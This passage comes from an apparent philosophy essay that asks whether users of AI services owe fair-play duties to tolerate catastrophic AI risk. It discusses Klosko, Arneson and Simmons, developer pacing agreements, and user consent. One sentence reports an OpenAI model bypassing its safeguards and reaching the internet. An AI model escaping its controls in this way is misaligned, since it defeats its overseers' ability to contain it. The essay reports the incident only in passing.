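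Nearly any industry can claim to help an army somehow, so the requirement that the package be necessary matters a lot. To use the indirect argument, an AI company would have to show that the country couldn't defend itself adequately without the company's product, not just that soldiers find it useful.

### Arneson's version for public goods

In a 1982 article, Richard Arneson had already denied that duties of fair play must be voluntary. Koltonski cites the article for a version of the principle that covers public goods and binds everyone who, on balance, benefits from receiving the good. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, defends a similar restriction with an example in which bandits threaten a farming village. Some of the farmers organise a rota of sentries, which makes the whole valley safer.

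Arneson agrees with Nozick that people can't put others in their debt just by giving them benefits. The person who throws books into houses could have asked for payment first. By going ahead without an agreement, he waives any complaint of unfair treatment, and the books are gifts. The sentries, by contrast, can't guard the valley without protecting every farm in it, and people starting a scheme for a public good usually can't feasibly negotiate with everyone first.

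A critic could reply that it is still wrong to make people pay for something they could not refuse. Arneson answers by separating two features of public goods. "No Exclusion" means that nobody can be kept from getting the good. "No Choice" means that if one person gets the good, everyone has to get some of it. An unencrypted radio broadcast has only the first feature, because people can leave their radios off. Arneson thinks charging those who leave them off would arguably be unfair. But where nobody can avoid the good, he thinks it makes no sense to insist that people choose it before they owe anything. He allows that he and his critics may have reached "rock-bottom disagreement" here.

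Klosko also rejects Simmons's view that free riders must mean to exploit others. If I take your car without permission, I wrong you even if I meant no harm, although I may not be to blame. A person can also free ride without doing anything. If robbers broke open a cash register near me and the money flew into my lap, I would be wrong to sit there and keep it.

These examples show that people can do wrong innocently or by doing nothing. But the car and the money belong to somebody else, and I could give them back. A farmer can't return the safety that the sentries provide, and it is less obvious that this safety ever belonged to them. Arneson still needs the principle of fairness to explain why the farmer owes the sentries anything.

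Arneson's version also covers more goods than Klosko's, because it doesn't require them to be indispensable. If a neighbour can't avoid the loudspeakers but would gladly give three days' work for them, she may well owe the one day assigned to her. This brings back Nozick's worry that people could put others in their debt whenever they liked. Arneson thinks that anyone may start a scheme, but that new schemes would soon crowd out old ones and stop producing a net benefit. But a person could acquire many duties before that happened, so Klosko's short list of indispensable goods protects people better.

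### Refusing an army and refusing a kidney

In National Defense Declined, Adam announces that he doesn't want the army's protection and won't contribute to it. The army protects him anyway, so the announcement is as close as he can come to turning the protection down. On Simmons's test, he owes nothing because he hasn't accepted the benefit. Klosko considers whether the announcement should free him from the obligation to contribute by looking at what happens when people refuse excludable goods.

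In Kidney, Beth will die without a transplant. The members of an organ scheme are willing to donate to one another, and in return they have priority when they need an organ. Clyde, a member who is a good match, offers Beth a kidney, but she refuses it. Even if her refusal is irrational, she clearly owes the scheme nothing.

In Kidney Received, Beth refuses as before, but the scheme's doctors sedate her and transplant the kidney anyway. Klosko thinks she still owes nothing. This seems to help Adam, because Klosko had based Adam's duty on the great value of the protection and on his having received it. Beth has received something just as valuable, yet she owes nothing because she refused it.

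In Insincere Rejection, Beth does want the transplant, but she would like to avoid any duty to the scheme. She has inside information that the doctors will operate whatever she says, so she refuses, and they operate. This time she owes her share, because she intended all along to get the kidney.

Klosko draws a general rule from these cases. Someone who refuses an excludable good has no duty to contribute, even if the good is vital and others force it on her, unless there is strong evidence that she really wanted it. Refusing an excludable good normally means going without it, so people rarely refuse one they want. Someone who refuses a public good gives up nothing, because she receives it anyway. If refusal alone cancelled the duty, everyone would have a reason to refuse, so Klosko requires more than Adam's word.

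A chatbot is an excludable good, so the stricter treatment of refusals doesn't apply to it. Under Klosko's rule, someone who sincerely declines a chatbot owes nothing for it, even if the company installs it on her phone.

### The alternative test

Klosko thinks that a person who refuses an indispensable public good must be sincere and have strong, reasonable arguments. He checks for both with the alternative test, asking how the person would cope if refusing the good really meant going without it. For example, someone who says he doesn't need the American military because he owns a Glock pistol fails the test.

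A person can pass the test without being sincere, though failing it is strong evidence of insincerity. In Klosko's example, Debby wants to escape her duty to contribute to defence, so she looks for a theory on which defence is unnecessary. She settles on libertarian anarchism, which sophisticated writers have developed in detail, so she may have a good answer to the alternative test. She still owes her share, because she doesn't sincerely hold the view.

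A pacifist can pass Klosko's test. Suppose Adam's religion forbids violence, and he objects to soldiers and police using it to keep him safe. If he is sincere, he will be willing to live without an army, however dire the consequences. Klosko requires him to show that his religion clearly conflicts with what the state requires of him, but not that it is reasonable. The belief may be moral rather than religious, but it must be central to his life. Klosko borrows a standard from the United States Supreme Court, which asked in a 1965 case on conscientious objection whether a belief fills the same place in a person's life as belief in God does for a believer. Even if Adam meets this standard, he may still have to contribute to other goods, such as public health.

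The test is how the pacifist would manage without an army. He might not manage at all, but he passes because he would accept that outcome. So it seems that someone can pass either by having a workable alternative or by being prepared to bear the loss. Very few people are prepared to bear the loss, and it is hard for others to check whether someone is.

A person could also be sincere but have no good argument. Beth didn't need one when she refused the kidney, so it may seem unfair to demand one from Adam. Klosko replies that Adam bears a burden of justification because he will get the protection anyway. This explains why a tax office should ask Adam for his reasons, but not yet why he owes anything if he sincerely doesn't want the protection.

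Klosko replies that the advantages of a belief can shape it without the believer noticing. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour when she can't reach them. Similarly, a man called Ernie might deny that people cause climate change because accepting that they do would commit him to policies he dislikes. Ernie then sees no benefit in those policies and concludes that he owes nothing towards them. Klosko thinks Ernie still owes his share, because his belief has no reasonable support. He quotes Arneson's 1982 article, which discusses a man who thinks that defence falls like manna from heaven. Arneson writes that if the man is to blame for his ignorance, "his obligation stands".

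This works well for factual mistakes like Ernie's, but less well for someone who has the facts right and cares less about safety than most people do. Adam might know how dangerous life without an army would be and still prefer the danger to the taxes. If he really would live with that danger, he seems to have as good a claim to be excused as the pacifist, even though his objection isn't religious.

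### Fair play or a duty to supply essential goods

Simmons thinks that Klosko's argument relies on an unstated natural duty to help supply essential goods locally, rather than on fairness. He calls it a "disguised Natural Duty theory", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A natural duty is one that everyone owes to everyone else, whatever they have done, such as the duty to help a drowning child. John Horton and Leslie Green make similar criticisms. Green argues that if everyone desperately needs something that only cooperation can provide, it is surely wrong not to provide it. This would be just as true for someone who got nothing from the scheme.

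Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replies that these critics overlook reciprocity, the requirement to make a suitable return for what one has received. He compares three people. Anne gets her defence from the efforts of Community C. Ben lives outside the protected area and gets none. Carl gets his from another country, D-land. If the duty came from other people's need for defence, Anne and Ben would be equally to blame for not contributing to C. But the members of C seem to have a stronger complaint against Anne. Carl owes his contribution to D-land. What each person has received explains who owes a duty and to whom.

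Klosko adds that natural duties are too weak to account for political duties. We condemn April if she lets a man drown in a swimming pool to save her shoes, but we don't condemn Dan if he won't enter a burning building that may collapse on him, even though a woman inside will die. A duty to rescue ends when it demands too great a sacrifice, but a state may demand heavy taxes or send people to war. Fair play can support such demands because it requires each person to bear burdens comparable to those of the other members, and an indispensable good can be worth heavy burdens.

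The philosopher Christopher Wellman tries to solve this problem by subtracting a person's benefits from her burdens. If someone pays April for her shoes, the rescue is less of a burden to her. On this view, a conscript's service is less of a burden than it seems, because the army also protects her. Klosko objects that April gets the money only if she rescues the man, whereas the conscript would be just as safe if she stayed at home, so there is no benefit to subtract from the burden of her service.

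Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, makes a similar argument against Rawls, who held that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions that "apply to us". Klosko argues that if people owed this duty to everyone, it would be too weak to require costly sacrifices. He argues that a stronger duty would have to rest on the essential goods that a particular set of institutions supplies, which would make it in effect a duty of fair play.

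The comparison of Anne, Ben and Carl is a good answer to the charge that receiving a benefit makes no difference in Klosko's theory, but it doesn't show that receiving one is enough to create an obligation. Nozick could say that neither Anne nor Ben owes anything. Simmons could say that Anne seems worse because we imagine she is glad of the protection, in which case she has accepted it. Reciprocity also leaves open what form the return should take, a question that Klosko took up in 2025.

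### The complaint that another scheme would have been better

People who need protection can still object to how they get it. Calvin Normore, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that fair play is "a powerfully conservative principle". People may gain from an existing scheme when they would have gained more from a different one, and the principle still requires them to do their part in the existing one. The encyclopedia replies that members may try to change a scheme while they have obligations under it, perhaps even by civil disobedience. The principle therefore doesn't forbid reform, but this reply is a weaker answer to someone who must contribute to an inferior scheme while campaigning for a better one.

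Arneson gives a stronger reply. He argues that a scheme must be "good enough" to create any duties, and that if it prevents a significantly better one from emerging, it is harmful rather than beneficial. He doesn't say how much better the alternative has to be, or how likely, but his reply, unlike the encyclopedia's, can release someone from the duty to contribute.

Klosko considers a man called White who would rather join a private protection association than rely on a state. Arguing within Rawls's theory, Klosko replies that it isn't clear that anything except a state can supply national defence. He adds that the form of the defence isn't arbitrary, because citizens choose it through fair democratic procedures.

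Both answers are weaker for AI. Companies, rather than voters, have made most of the decisions about how to develop it and how fast, and many of the same services could conceivably arrive through slower or more cautious development. Someone who wants those services but objects to how companies produce them has a better complaint than White does.

### Who decides what is indispensable

Klosko counts a good as essential to a community if there are strong, reasonable grounds for believing that its members regard it, or *should* regard it, as necessary for an acceptable life. Because of the "should", other people can overrule someone's opinion of what she needs. Klosko allows for people who benefit much less because of their unusual beliefs, but he expects them to be rare.

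Wellman objects that this is paternalistic, because people should decide for themselves "whether and precisely how" others may benefit them. Klosko replies that Wellman's own view has the same problem. Wellman thinks the state may force people to help rescue others from danger, and to do this it must decide what those others need without asking them. Arneson replies that paternalism restricts a person's liberty for her own good, whereas fair play restricts it for the sake of the people who have contributed. That seems right, but a critic can still object that somebody else decides for the person that she has benefited.

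The people who make that decision may also have a stake in it. A government gains by persuading itself that nobody could live without what it supplies, just as Ernie gains from his view of the climate. Klosko therefore puts the burden on the state to show that each person benefits enough. He thinks this is easy to show for national defence and for law and order.

In another of Klosko's examples, it is much harder to show that people cannot do without a benefit. In the mid-1980s, New Zealand refused to let ships carrying nuclear weapons into its harbours, although its Western allies' nuclear forces protected it. The allies could have accused it of free riding. To justify the charge, Klosko says, they would have had to show that New Zealanders could not have survived without nuclear protection, and he doubts that the allies could have shown this. By the same standard, a provider who asks people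 to live with a danger in return for a benefit has to show that they need the benefit, not just that they enjoy it.

Koltonski thinks that the focus on indispensability addresses the wrong question. If a good is indispensable, others can be confident that a person benefits from it, and so can judge what she owes. But this confidence doesn't show that she owes anything, which is what Nozick and Simmons doubted. Klosko's own example of two neighbours with a shared pavement illustrates the problem. He says that one of them, Gold, has a duty to help shovel the snow, but wouldn't be acting unfairly if he refused, because the benefit is small and he must judge for himself what he owes. It is hard to see how both claims can be true if the duty is one of fairness.

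Koltonski bases the duty to contribute on reliance instead of benefit. A person relies on a scheme when what it provides plays a real part in her plans, whether or not she knows that a scheme provides it. He imagines neighbours who put on weekly concerts. Baltazar hears the concerts on his daily evening walk and enjoys the music, but he would take the same walk without it. Muller runs a research firm and invites job candidates to dinner on concert nights, because the concerts make the neighbourhood attractive to them. Both benefit, but only Muller owes a contribution, because only she has built the concerts into her plans.

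Koltonski's account handles trivial goods more convincingly than Klosko's, and it still covers important ones such as police protection and clean water, which almost nobody can help relying on. It also connects the duty with something the person does, which partly meets the demand for voluntary acceptance. But people can come to rely on a good because others have removed the alternatives. Koltonski therefore adds that the duty doesn't hold if the scheme's members forced a person to rely on it by unjustifiably taking away her rightful opportunity to provide the good for herself.

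## Whether AI services are a cooperative scheme or a purchase

Nozick's objection applies to people who get a benefit without asking for it, so someone who signs up for a chatbot or a coding assistant can't use it to deny that she owes something for the service.

The premise that AI services form a cooperative scheme is harder to establish for these users. The fifth neighbour owed his work to the four people who had dug the well, and he would have had no such duty without them.

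Providers can withhold AI services, which answers Nozick's objection but also lets them set a price, and this makes the fair play argument harder to defend. Arneson holds that fair play doesn't apply where people could have made a contract instead. Simmons thinks the opposite, that the principle applies most clearly to benefits people have to go and get.

Garrett Cullity's example of a train seems to favour Simmons. Passengers are on their honour to put a dollar in a collection box, and one man rides without paying. The railway could keep him off the train, so the ride is an excludable good, yet he seems to be free riding on the honest passengers. Arneson replies that the passengers get two goods, the ride and the low fare. The railway can offer the low fare because it doesn't have to pay for monitoring, and no passenger can be denied it. The man treats the others unfairly over the low fare.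 The defender can use this reply, because it implies that a person can buy a service and still owe other people for what their cooperation adds to it.

### Looking for the cooperators

Hart's principle requires people who restrict their own liberty under common rules, and the company may seem to fit that description. Its engineers work hard and its investors risk their money, but wages and the prospect of profit repay them. Companies also hold back at times. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. But a restaurant that closes for a week to get rid of rats also loses money, and its regulars don't owe it anything for that, because businesses shouldn't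 endanger people in the first place.

The people whose writing went into the training data have a better claim. A retired engineer who spent ten years answering questions on a programming forum may have helped make today's coding assistants useful, and nobody paid her for it. But she wasn't following a rule that also applies to people who use AI. Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, uses this point to distinguish fair play from gratitude. If you help me start my car, I should be grateful, but no rule requires me to do anything in particular in return. The engineer might have a claim to payment against a company that used her writing without permission, but it would be strange if users owed it to her to put up with a danger that threatens her too.

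Users of the same AI product come closer to being a cooperative scheme. Suppose a company trains its model on users' conversations unless they switch this off. A million people leave the setting on, and the model gets better at tax questions. A man who switched it off gets better tax advice too. He has gained from other people's data while keeping his own, which looks a lot like taking a bucket of water from the well. But the company offers the switch to everybody, so he breaks no rule. Many of the others have presumably never looked at the setting, let alone left it on for his sake. Simmons holds that people are not in a cooperative scheme if they are unaware of cooperating and have no common plan or purpose. Even if the users did have a rule about sharing data, the man would owe them only his data.

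Everyone exposed to the danger bears a burden, but not by restricting their own liberty. Similarly, people who live downwind of a chemical plant aren't partners in it, even if they buy the paint it makes. A defender of the fair-play argument could answer that the public does hold back, since voters could demand a ban on AI and mostly don't. That restraint might count if a shared rule required it, but people who don't campaign for a ban may never have considered demanding one.

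### The strongest case for a scheme

The defender's argument is stronger if it combines these contributions. Millions of people wrote the text, taxpayers funded much of the university research, and users' corrections improve the models for other users. No company could have produced all this alone. Arneson's treatment of the train then suggests that a subscriber's fee pays for access to the service, while the service's quality depends on many people whom the fee doesn't repay.

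One objection is that users never meant to cooperate. Arneson agrees that a scheme depends on its members' intentions, but he thinks a "latent intention" may be enough. Fair play might already apply to people if, once they understood how their actions fit together, they would accept that they were in effect cooperating and would then intend to do so. If they still wouldn't form the intention, he says, they have no such obligations. So it matters what users would say if someone explained how their conversations improve the model. Volunteers who maintain free software might well say they were building something together, but subscribers to an AI service seem more likely to say they are customers.

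Joint production isn't enough, either. Millions of people have shaped English, and each of them learned it from others, but nobody owes a share of the burdens of English. Public investment fits the principle better, because taxpayers pay under common rules. But that scheme is the state, and a user who pays her taxes has done her part in it.

Simmons allows that a whole society may be a cooperative venture in a loose sense, if public rules guide people's conduct in ways that benefit everyone. He doesn't think fair play applies to such a venture, because the principle gets its plausibility from cases like the well, where people knowingly work together. AI development looks like a scheme only in this loose sense. It is even looser than a state, since no common set of rules covers the engineer on the forum, the taxpayer and the man with the tax questions.

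### The case for a purchase

Simmons says that citizens think they buy public services from a central authority, and may feel that if they owe anything, they owe it to the government and not to the people around them. One can reply that these citizens misunderstand their state, but this reply doesn't apply to an AI subscriber, who is right to think she is buying something from a company.

Simmons also argues that modern political societies are too large and impersonal to be cooperative enterprises. Arneson disagrees, because he thinks most people who pay their taxes and obey the law see themselves as contributing to a common practice. Even if he is right about taxpayers, the AI argument requires that people who pay for software see themselves the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a political community could survive if its members saw one another only as purchasers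 of government services who comply under threat. Perhaps it couldn't, but a software company can survive with customers who never think about one another.

The encyclopedia also describes an argument by Durning, who in 2003 distinguished cooperation from mere compliance. People cooperate, in this sense, if they do what the law says because the law says it, and merely comply if they do so for other reasons, such as fear of punishment. If the benefits would be the same either way, Durning sees no reason to credit them to cooperation, or to think that recipients therefore owe a debt of fair play.

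The honest passengers pass this test. If they paid only when an inspector was watching, the railway would have to hire inspectors and the fare would go up. AI companies also set rules for their users, such as a ban on writing scam emails, but if everyone obeyed these rules only to avoid losing their accounts, a subscriber's chatbot would work just as well. Durning's test may be too strict in general, since a neighbour who helped to dig the well because he was afraid of gossip has still given up ten days. But it does show that little of what a user gets from an AI service depends on other users' willingness to cooperate.

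If AI services are a purchase, the buyer normally owes the seller nothing beyond the price. Unless the terms of service say otherwise, a subscriber who pays $20 a month can't be charged extra for the sacrifices of the company's staff, or told that she must also tolerate a danger.

Paying the price may not settle what a user owes to other people. A shirt can be cheap because the factory pours its dye into a river, and someone who has paid for the shirt in full may still owe something to the people downstream. The same may be true of AI users if AI services are cheap partly because companies don't pay for the risk they impose on everyone. But this kind of debt doesn't support the defender's argument, because the buyer might owe the people downstream some help in getting the river cleaned without owing it to anyone to stop objecting to the dye.

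The danger isn't part of what the company sells, either. Someone who buys a firework takes on some risk of burning her fingers. But she doesn't take on the risk that the factory might explode and flatten the town by buying one, and her neighbour who never buys fireworks faces the same risk.

### Four users

The subscriber is the simplest case. She pays the company's price and gets the service. If the company also trains on her conversations, she has given it something on top of her fee, and may have done more for other users than they have for her.

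A man who uses the free version looks more like a free rider because he pays no money, but if the company trains on his chats, he does give something in return. The chats could be his side of a purchase, in which case he has met its terms, or a contribution to a cooperative scheme, in which case he has done his part and others may owe him something. He would give nothing back only if he switched the training off. Even then, the company chose to offer the service free with that option, so on Arneson's view it has given him a gift.

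The third user runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. She owes the developer whatever the licence requires. The developer can't take back copies already downloaded, but the user had to download hers, so she has accepted the benefit.

Her way of using AI could come closest to the case of the well. Suppose a group of volunteers repairs and improves the model under a rule that anyone who uses their version must share their own improvements. If she builds a product on their version and keeps her improvements secret, she is free riding, and the volunteers can fairly complain. But she owes them only her improvements, because the rule doesn't cover danger.

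The fourth user works in an insurance office, where his manager tells him to draft letters with AI. His employer chose the service, pays for it and gets most of the benefit. He may like the tool and go home earlier because of it, but he is benefiting from an arrangement between two companies. Similarly, if his employer paid for a taxi to take him across town, he wouldn't owe the driver a second fare, even if he enjoyed the ride. If the arrangement between the companies created an obligation of fair play, it would fall first on his employer.

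### Whether the scheme would be just

Even if AI services are a cooperative scheme, under Rawls's condition the scheme must be just before anyone owes it anything. Companies set most of its terms, including which models to train and when to release them. In a footnote, Simmons says that only reasonably democratic communities are candidates for an account of political obligation based on fair play, because we can see political life as a voluntary joint venture only in those communities. Users of AI don't vote on what the companies do. At most they can leave, which gives them some influence over prices and features.

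More people gain from AI than make the decisions about it. Users gain from the services. Investors hope to gain much more, and they put $81.3 billion into Anthropic when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Many ordinary savers have a stake too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about a third of American wealth depends on shares tied to AI. But a catastrophe would harm people who own no shares just as much.

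The defender could avoid much of this by adopting Simmons's more lenient view of justice. Simmons argues that a scheme can bind a person it treats fairly even if it treats others unfairly. Burdens would still be proportional to benefits, and someone who thinks the whole deal unfair could refuse the benefits and owe nothing. On this view, a subscriber who is treated fairly might be obliged to do her part even if the scheme is unjust to others.

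This works for digging, because people can dig for different lengths of time. Simmons admits that it can't fully work where burdens can't be distributed unequally, and catastrophic AI risk is such a burden. A founder with shares worth a billion dollars and a student who uses the free version for homework would both die. If burdens should match benefits, the founder ought to bear far more of the risk than the student, but nobody can arrange that. If the student decides the deal is unfair, she can give up the chatbot, but she will still be in danger.

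A defender might answer that no state is perfectly just either, and that companies could share their gains more widely and let the public set limits on the risk. But then users would owe nothing until companies made those changes.

### Developers who hold back

Fair play fits the relations between AI companies much better than those between a company and its customers. Suppose two developers agree to wait before training a more powerful model. Each company's waiting makes both of them safer, which is worth 2 units to each. A company that races while the other waits gains a lead worth 3 units at the other's expense.

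| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **Race** | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 |

Each number is what a company gets from the choice in its row. A company does better by racing whatever the other does, but each gets 4 if both wait and nothing if both race. A company that races alone gets 5, and all of it depends on the other's restraint, which makes the company safer and gives it a lead.

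This is almost exactly Hart's case. The developers restrict their liberty under a common rule, at some sacrifice, and the racer takes the benefit without restricting his own. He also can't make up for it by donating to safety research. Tosi argues that part of the burden everyone takes on is giving up the choice of how to repay, so the racer owes the others the same restraint they have shown.

Employees of leading AI companies described this problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signers wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

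The letter's signers want to prepare for coordination later and don't call for a change of pace now, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter doesn't require anyone to slow down, and most signers can't commit their employers, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A company that speeds up therefore isn't free riding on the signers. One signer, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

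Some of what was missing appeared over the following months. In a letter of 4 September, state lawmakers called on the leading developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). About a week later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

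Anthropic's delay is real restraint, but it follows a rule Anthropic made for itself. A rival that continues during those six weeks may profit from the delay without breaking any rule the two companies share. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's leaders called for common standards on the same day, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. A complaint about losing out in this way would be much stronger once those standards existed.

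Six companies do share some rules. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A signatory that skimped on its audit would free ride on the public trust earned by the others' audits. But these commitments don't limit how fast anyone builds more powerful models.

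A developer that signs an agreement to slow down and then breaks it has broken a promise, so we don't need fair play to explain what it did wrong. The principle matters more for a developer that refuses to sign. Nozick would say such a developer never asked for anyone's restraint. On Klosko's view, it may still owe its share of restraint, because protection from a catastrophe is a good that nobody can do without. Simmons could add that a developer that speeds up *because* the others have slowed down has gone out of its way to take a benefit, much as Jones did when he went to the well at night.

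The outsider has two better excuses. First, it might say that its restraint would achieve nothing, because developers in another country will race anyway. Arneson thinks it isn't unfair to withhold a contribution that would benefit nobody. Simmons disagrees. His lawn-watering case counts against the outsider if the agreement is working and one more racer would make no difference. If the agreement has already failed, the outsider has no benefit to repay, so Arneson's answer seems right in that case.

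The other excuse is that the agreement is unfair. A small developer could complain that the leaders want to slow everyone down only after they have got ahead. Rivals who agree to restrain themselves can also be a cartel. Firms that fix a high price give up sales under a common rule, and a firm that undercuts them gains from their restraint. It still owes them nothing, because the scheme exploits their customers. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of its article on the pause, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A slowdown differs morally from price-fixing in that it can protect people outside the industry, but whether it does depends on its terms.

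Users would also have a part in such a scheme. If developers held back, their customers would wait longer for better models and perhaps pay more in the meantime. A user who wanted the safety but kept switching to whichever company broke the agreement would help that company profit from the others' restraint. She might well owe patience to the developers who kept the agreement and to the users who waited. She could choose whether to take on that burden, and doing so would help reduce the danger.

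## What users of AI know, choose and agree to

Users could refuse the burden of waiting longer for a safer product, but nobody can refuse catastrophic AI risk. A defender of the argument may still say that users have accepted that risk. Most subscribers pass Simmons's test for accepting a benefit, which is that a person takes it willingly and knowingly. To show that they have also accepted the risk, the defender has to consider what they know about it, how free they were to choose, and what they were choosing.

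### The case that informed users accept the danger

AI developers have warned about the danger in public for years. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) describes the extensive press coverage of the 2023 extinction statement, which Schneier signed, including a BBC story headlined "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a more recent warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. It also reports an estimate by the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity.

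Many people have presumably heard some of this and kept their subscriptions. Suppose Maya, a software engineer, has read the warnings and thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe, but pays $20 a month for a coding assistant. If a skier read an avalanche warning and ducked under the rope, most of us would say she had accepted the risk. The defender can say the same about Maya, who also knows about the risk and is under no pressure to subscribe.

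The journalist Sigal Samuel replied to this kind of argument in an article for the news site Vox, under the heading "Our use is our consent" (Samuel 2024, *Objection 1*). She grants that ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch and that many of them really liked it, but she denies that they consented to what the companies are doing. She argues that much of the public doesn't know the true benefits and drawbacks of AI, and that people often feel pressure to use technology they would rather avoid. She adds that using a particular AI system isn't the same as consenting to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose reasoning machine that surpasses humans.

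Her points about ignorance and pressure don't apply to Maya, so they can't refute the defender's best case, though they may still apply to most other users.

### What users know about the danger

Samuel illustrates public ignorance with energy use, asking how many people know that AI has led companies such as Google and Microsoft to back away from their climate pledges. But someone could know about AI's energy use without knowing about its catastrophic risks, or vice versa, so we need evidence of what people know about catastrophic risk in particular.

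Polls provide some evidence, though mostly about the public rather than users. In a 2025 YouGov poll, roughly four in ten Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew's question covers everything from lost jobs to faked videos, so the answers are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

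If users resemble the rest of the public, most of them aren't worried about extinction. Some may never have heard the warnings, and a person who has never heard of a danger hasn't accepted it. Others may have heard the warnings and decided they were nonsense, and it is less clear whether they have accepted the danger. Klosko and Arneson hold that ignorance doesn't excuse a person who is to blame for it, so a defender could say that these sceptics should have listened. But experts disagree about the danger too, and a user who sides with the more optimistic ones is hardly to blame.

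Schneier signed the extinction statement, but wrote later that week that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI is comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and so worth taking seriously without panic. If someone who signed the warning understood it this way, we can't infer much about what ordinary users learned from the headlines.

Samuel says consent normally means *informed* consent, but this doesn't require anyone to know how likely the harm is. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug can consent even though the researchers can't tell her the odds, as long as they tell her that. AI users could accept an uncertain danger in the same way. But the researchers must explain the danger to the volunteer before she takes the drug. An executive who warns about extinction in an open letter hasn't explained the danger to a customer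 who signs up the following week.

### How free the choice is

Samuel compares AI with social media. She says she wouldn't be on X, formerly Twitter, if people didn't see it as important for her work as a journalist. She mentions a survey in which many young people wished nobody had invented social media platforms but felt pressure to use them.

Some workers feel similar pressure to use AI. For the Dazed magazine article *Not everyone wants to use AI*, Bekele (2025) interviewed Noella Williams, who opposes AI because of its environmental impact. As a social media coordinator, Williams had to produce around 15 posts a day, and she says she was encouraged to write them with ChatGPT. Her employer didn't formally require it, but the workload made it hard to avoid. The article also describes a leaked 2025 memo by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. Lütke wrote that AI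 use would become part of performance reviews, and that teams would have to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more resources.

Other people use AI without deciding to. Bekele counts AI summaries in search results and automatic integrations as part of what she calls a "consent collapse". Someone who looks up a train time may get an AI-written answer above the links, and someone who opens a document at work may find an assistant built into the program. Under Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), people agree to the terms by using the company's services, even if they aren't signed in. This may be enough for a contract, but the person looking up a train time hasn't shown that they're willing to accept anything beyond an answer about the train.

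These examples don't tell us how common the pressure is, and Samuel's own is one of the weaker ones. She joined X because it was useful for her career, much as a plumber buys a van for work. If that sort of pressure made consent invalid, few people could validly consent to anything connected with their work. Williams has a better complaint, because her employer gave her a workload that was hard to manage without the tool. A worker whose pay depends on a performance review has even less freedom to refuse.

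Maya faces none of these pressures, but her choice still differs from the skier's because she would face the same danger without her coding assistant. The skier could have avoided the avalanche by staying behind the rope. The defender can truthfully say that Maya chose the assistant freely *despite* knowing about the danger, but that doesn't mean she accepted the danger, any more than someone who keeps buying bread during a war accepts the war.

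### Today's product and the next one

Samuel supports her point about AGI by distinguishing it from narrow AI, which people build for a particular task such as translation. She praises the AI that predicts how proteins fold, and argues that people can welcome such tools without wanting a machine that outperforms them at everything.

This distinction doesn't fit the products most users have. The same chatbot can write a grocery list, fix a program and explain a tax form, so it is already fairly general. Someone who uses it every day can't easily claim to have wanted only narrow AI. A better distinction is between using a system that already exists and wanting companies to build a more powerful one. Maya may think today's coding assistant is safe enough and wish its developer wouldn't build anything more powerful.

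According to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), companies such as OpenAI and Meta want to go beyond conversational chatbots and build "superintelligence". Many of their potential customers seem not to want this. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The result may overstate the opposition, because the institute campaigns for restrictions on AI and it is hard to disagree with waiting for proof of safety. It is still evidence against treating each new subscription as support for building superintelligence.

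Knowing what a seller will do with your money is different from agreeing to it. If a bakery announces that it will spend its profits on a noisy nightclub next door to you, you can buy a loaf and still object to the noise. You may have helped to pay for the nightclub, and that may matter in other ways, but you haven't given anyone permission to keep you awake. The defender could point out that AI companies are open about their plans. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, describe its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This means that Maya knows what her money may help to pay for, but not that she has agreed to it.

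Consent is also limited by its subject, scope and duration, according to an article about AI agents that carry out tasks for people, published by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre. If you let a driver take your car on an errand, you haven't authorised every journey. If you tell an AI assistant on Monday to hire a contractor and cancel on Tuesday, it should stop acting on Monday's instruction.

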